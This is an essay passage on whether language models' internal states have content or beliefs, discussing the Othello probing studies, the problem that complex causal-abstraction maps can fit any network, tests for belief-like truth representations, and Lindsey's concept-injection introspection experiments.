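Grammar concerns only language, but in 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of a network that had to keep track of the colours of discs in the board game Othello, which its input did not describe. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over to his own colour, so a list of moves shows where the discs are but not which colour each one is now. Li and colleagues trained the network only on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves.

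Each of the 64 squares on an Othello board can be empty, black or white, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁰ arrangements, though play can reach only some of them. Probes could nevertheless recover the state of the board from the network's activations. Li and colleagues thought the network stored it in a non-linear form, but Neel Nanda and colleagues recovered it with linear probes the same year. The researchers then altered the activations to flip the probe's reading of a square. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it was given stayed the same.

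As Millière and Buckner explain, this is strong evidence that the network exploited a match between its inner states and the board. It meets the condition on use, since the network's success depended on the match. It also partly provides a standard of correctness. If a state registers a black disc where there is a white one, the network is liable to predict an illegal move, and training corrected predictions of that kind. The training didn't require anyone to label the squares. The researchers chose which squares to look for, but the network had already learned to tell them apart.

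Two later studies, from 2024, found that the network calculated the board by adding up the results of many local rules rather than by one consistent method. For example, one rule might treat a square as empty until its name appears in the list of moves, while another might predict the colour of a disc from the last few moves nearby. Some of the rules conflict, but the combined answer is usually right.

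This does not show that the network's states have no content. People often find their way around a city using a jumble of landmarks and habits, and their memories are still about the city. But it does make it harder to say that the network represents the board as a whole rather than individual squares. If one rule registers a disc as black and another as white, there may be no fact about which colour the network takes it to be. There is also no evidence that the network plays out possible moves in advance, as a person planning a game would. The case that the Othello network's states have content is therefore stronger than the case that they are beliefs.

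### Maps that fit anything

Researchers also use interventions to argue that a network carries out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily such arguments can go wrong. In one of its tasks, a language model has to complete sentences like "Ava and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ava". The proposed algorithm uses a single inner variable to record whether the repeated name is the first or the second, then answers with the other name.

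The test uses a map, φ, that translates the network's state into a new list of numbers. One part of the list is supposed to be the algorithm's variable. The experimenters run the network on one sentence, replace that part with the value it has for another sentence, translate the list back into a state and let the network finish. If the second sentence reads "Ava gave it to", the swap should change the answer from "Ava" to "Ben". The map's score is the percentage of cases in which the network answers as the algorithm would. A computer adjusts φ to maximize the score, then measures the score on new sentences.

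Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map φ can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that the network's state never loses information about the input, and that in every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it. A powerful enough map can then do most of the computation itself, by recovering the input, working out the algorithm's answer and picking a state that produces that answer.

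Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice with the Pythia models, which are language models of different sizes. Non-linear maps reached scores of 100% on untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task. The largest model they used began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, a complicated map scored over 80% on a small untrained network.

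Putnam's argument, if sound, would make it trivial to claim that a system implements a computation. These results raise the same problem for network experiments, because a high score is little evidence of implementation if an untrained network can also get one.

The same paper suggests some remedies. Linear maps scored close to 100% only once the model had finished training, and their scores rose roughly as the model improved. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training, the score fell sharply. A sensible restriction would therefore require experimenters to choose a simple kind of map before seeing the results, test it on new names as well as new sentences, and check that the same kind of map fails on an untrained copy of the model. It would also require the map to do less of the calculation than the model does.

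Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps but admit that they cannot formally justify this. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Allowing only linear maps could also miss real content, since researchers have found small networks that store sequences non-linearly. However, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found such a non-linear state with a confirmed causal role in a pretrained large language model. This only mildly supports the restriction, because most researchers have looked with linear tools.

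### From representation to belief

A state could meet all five conditions and still not be a belief, just as the states of early vision are not beliefs. For instance, the state that tracks a plural subject might affect only the next verb.

Beliefs also need whole propositions as their contents. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers points out that probes usually find concepts, such as *cat*, rather than propositions, such as that the cat sat on the mat. Investigators can train a probe to look for a proposition, but they need a separate probe for each one, so they will not discover any they had not thought of. He also discusses the objection that correlations are easy to find and do not guarantee that a state represents the proposition. A method by Feng and colleagues is more promising because it uses the way propositions are built from parts. If a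 text says that Ava lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Bergen, a model has to mark which person goes with which city. Investigators who can read those marks can assemble the propositions.

But a model may register that a text *says* Ava lives in Oslo without taking it to be true. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an inner state must meet to be like a belief, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

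- **Accuracy:** the state should track what is true.
- **Coherence:** it should be consistent, so that the model does not treat a claim and its denial as both true.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state in producing its output.

To meet the condition of accuracy, a state must be right often enough for its mistakes to be recognisable as mistakes. It need not always be right, because people can have false beliefs.

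Levinstein and Herrmann tested some popular probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. After training on one set of statements, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. This could happen if a probe learned to respond to city names that appear next to the right country. It would correctly mark "Oslo is in Norway" as true and "Oslo is in Peru" as false. But it would also mark "Oslo is not in Norway" as true and "Oslo is not in Peru" as false, getting every negation wrong.

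The probes failed on coherence and uniformity, so they did not find a state that plays the role of belief. This does not show that the models had no such state, because the probes may have targeted the wrong place.

Measuring *how strongly* a model believes something is harder still. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued in 2025 that all the usual methods are unreliable. A model's stated confidence is generated text and can vary between attempts. The proportion of repeated attempts that give the same answer depends on settings the user controls. The probabilities the network assigns to words are not the same as confidence in what the words mean. If a model gives "rain" 40%, "showers" 35% and "sunshine" 25%, its confidence in wet weather might be 75%, but we can't tell from the numbers alone that the first two should be added.

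A better test of belief would intervene on an internal state and check whether it is connected to evidence, inference and action as a belief would be. Suppose investigators find a state that seems to register that it is raining in Bergen. If the state is a belief, switching it to "dry" should make the model stop recommending an umbrella, predict that washing on a line in Bergen will dry, and answer no when asked in French whether it is raining. A new weather report should also change the state. If the switch changes only the answer to one English question, the state is more like a habit of saying "rain" than a belief.

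Role play offers another check. Asking the model to pretend that Bergen is sunny should change its words without changing the state. This would distinguish what the model takes to be true from what it says, which conversation alone cannot do reliably.

Chalmers suggests looking for *generalised* propositional attitudes, which play some of the roles of beliefs and desires but need not share every feature of human ones. This is a sensible research aim, as long as researchers who find one don't conclude from that alone that the model has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

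### Injected concepts

Some of the most striking interventions concern what a model says about its own states. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted patterns of activation into several of the company's Claude models and asked whether they could detect them. In the main experiment of Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, each pattern stood for one of 50 words. To obtain the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words:

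v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to one of its layers and asked whether it detected one. A trial was a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. The required order excludes cases where a model starts talking about bread and then guesses the reason from its own output.

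Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether the patterns just made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not say yes any more often. A failed trial could still reflect the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm.

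In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered "bread" to an unrelated prompt, then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally replied that the answer was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the answer, it gave that reply less often and sometimes made up a reason for its choice. Injecting an unrelated word had a weaker effect, and injecting "bread" after the answer did not have a similar effect.

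These experiments do well on some of the conditions. Lindsey names the vehicle and finds it by simple subtraction rather than with a flexible map. Changing it affects what the model says in the predicted way, at least some of the time. The "bread" experiment also comes close to deliberately producing a misrepresentation. If the earlier state registers what the model was about to say, the injection gives that state a wrong value, and the model then makes a false claim. A critic could reply that the injection gave the model a real impulse to say "bread", in which case its claim was not simply false.

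The experiments show less about what the patterns represent. The pattern for "bread" comes from prompts that contain the word, so it could represent bread, the word "bread" or conversations about bread. Lindsey warns that his patterns may have meanings other than the ones he intended. They also represent concepts rather than propositions, and a concept such as bread is neither true nor false.

The report of an injection can be true or false, so it is a better candidate for a state about another state. But the mechanism may be simple. Lindsey suggests that the model may have something like an alarm for activations that do not fit their context, which developed in training for some other purpose. Even random patterns, at a higher strength, led the model to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials. It matters for a historical theory that training included no injections, because the alarm then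 cannot have been selected for detecting them, though it might have been selected for detecting anything out of place.

If such reports became reliable, they would help show that a model's inner states are available for reasoning and speech, as beliefs normally are. The models succeeded 20% of the time, which shows that this is possible for some states in special conditions. Lindsey stresses that failure is the norm, and that he does not try to settle whether the models have subjective experience.

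### Which results would convince whom

Someone who thinks aboutness requires experience would not accept any of these tests, because a system that feels nothing could pass them all. Even the unconscious states that guide Ava's hand to her cup would probably pass, yet Searle and Mendelovici deny that those states have content. Only evidence that the machine was conscious would persuade such a person, and a model's reports of its inner states are weak evidence of that, since it learns from human writing how people describe their experiences.

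Searle's appeal to the causal powers of the brain leads to the same result for a different reason. Nobody can design an experiment to detect those powers until someone identifies them. Experiments that succeed in explaining a network's behaviour by its calculations might even strengthen his case, because the more complete the explanation, the closer it comes to the kind of formal explanation that he took as a reason to stop crediting a robot with a mind.

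Other theories leave more for an experiment to decide, although their followers would look for different things.

| Theory | Evidence that a state is about C, or that the system has beliefs | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism (Dennett) | One set of beliefs and aims predicts the system's behaviour across many tasks and roles | Its choices change with the wording, and no stable aims explain why |
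| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Breaking the link between C and the state also stops the false alarms, but not the reverse | The false alarms continue without the link to C |
| Consumer teleosemantics (Millikan) | Training records show that later layers came to rely on the state because C was present | Relying on the state worked equally well without C |
| Response functions (Neander) | Training strengthened the state's response to C itself | Training strengthened a response to something else, as with snow in the pictures of wolves |
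| Learned indication (later Dretske) | The state gained control of an action because it indicated C | The state controlled the action before any learning |
| Task functions (Shea) | Erasing the information about C spoils a learned task, and correcting a wrong value restores it | The system performs just as well after the erasure |
| Structural correspondence | Altering one relation among the states changes behaviour as the matching change in the world would | The match appears only under a map that also fits an untrained network |
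| Conceptual role | A change to the state carries over to negations, conclusions and other wordings | The change affects only one form of words |
| Phenomenal intentionality | Only evidence that the system has the right experiences | Evidence that it has no experiences |
| Causal powers of the brain (Searle) | Evidence that it shares whatever powers cause minds in brains | A formal program explains everything it does |
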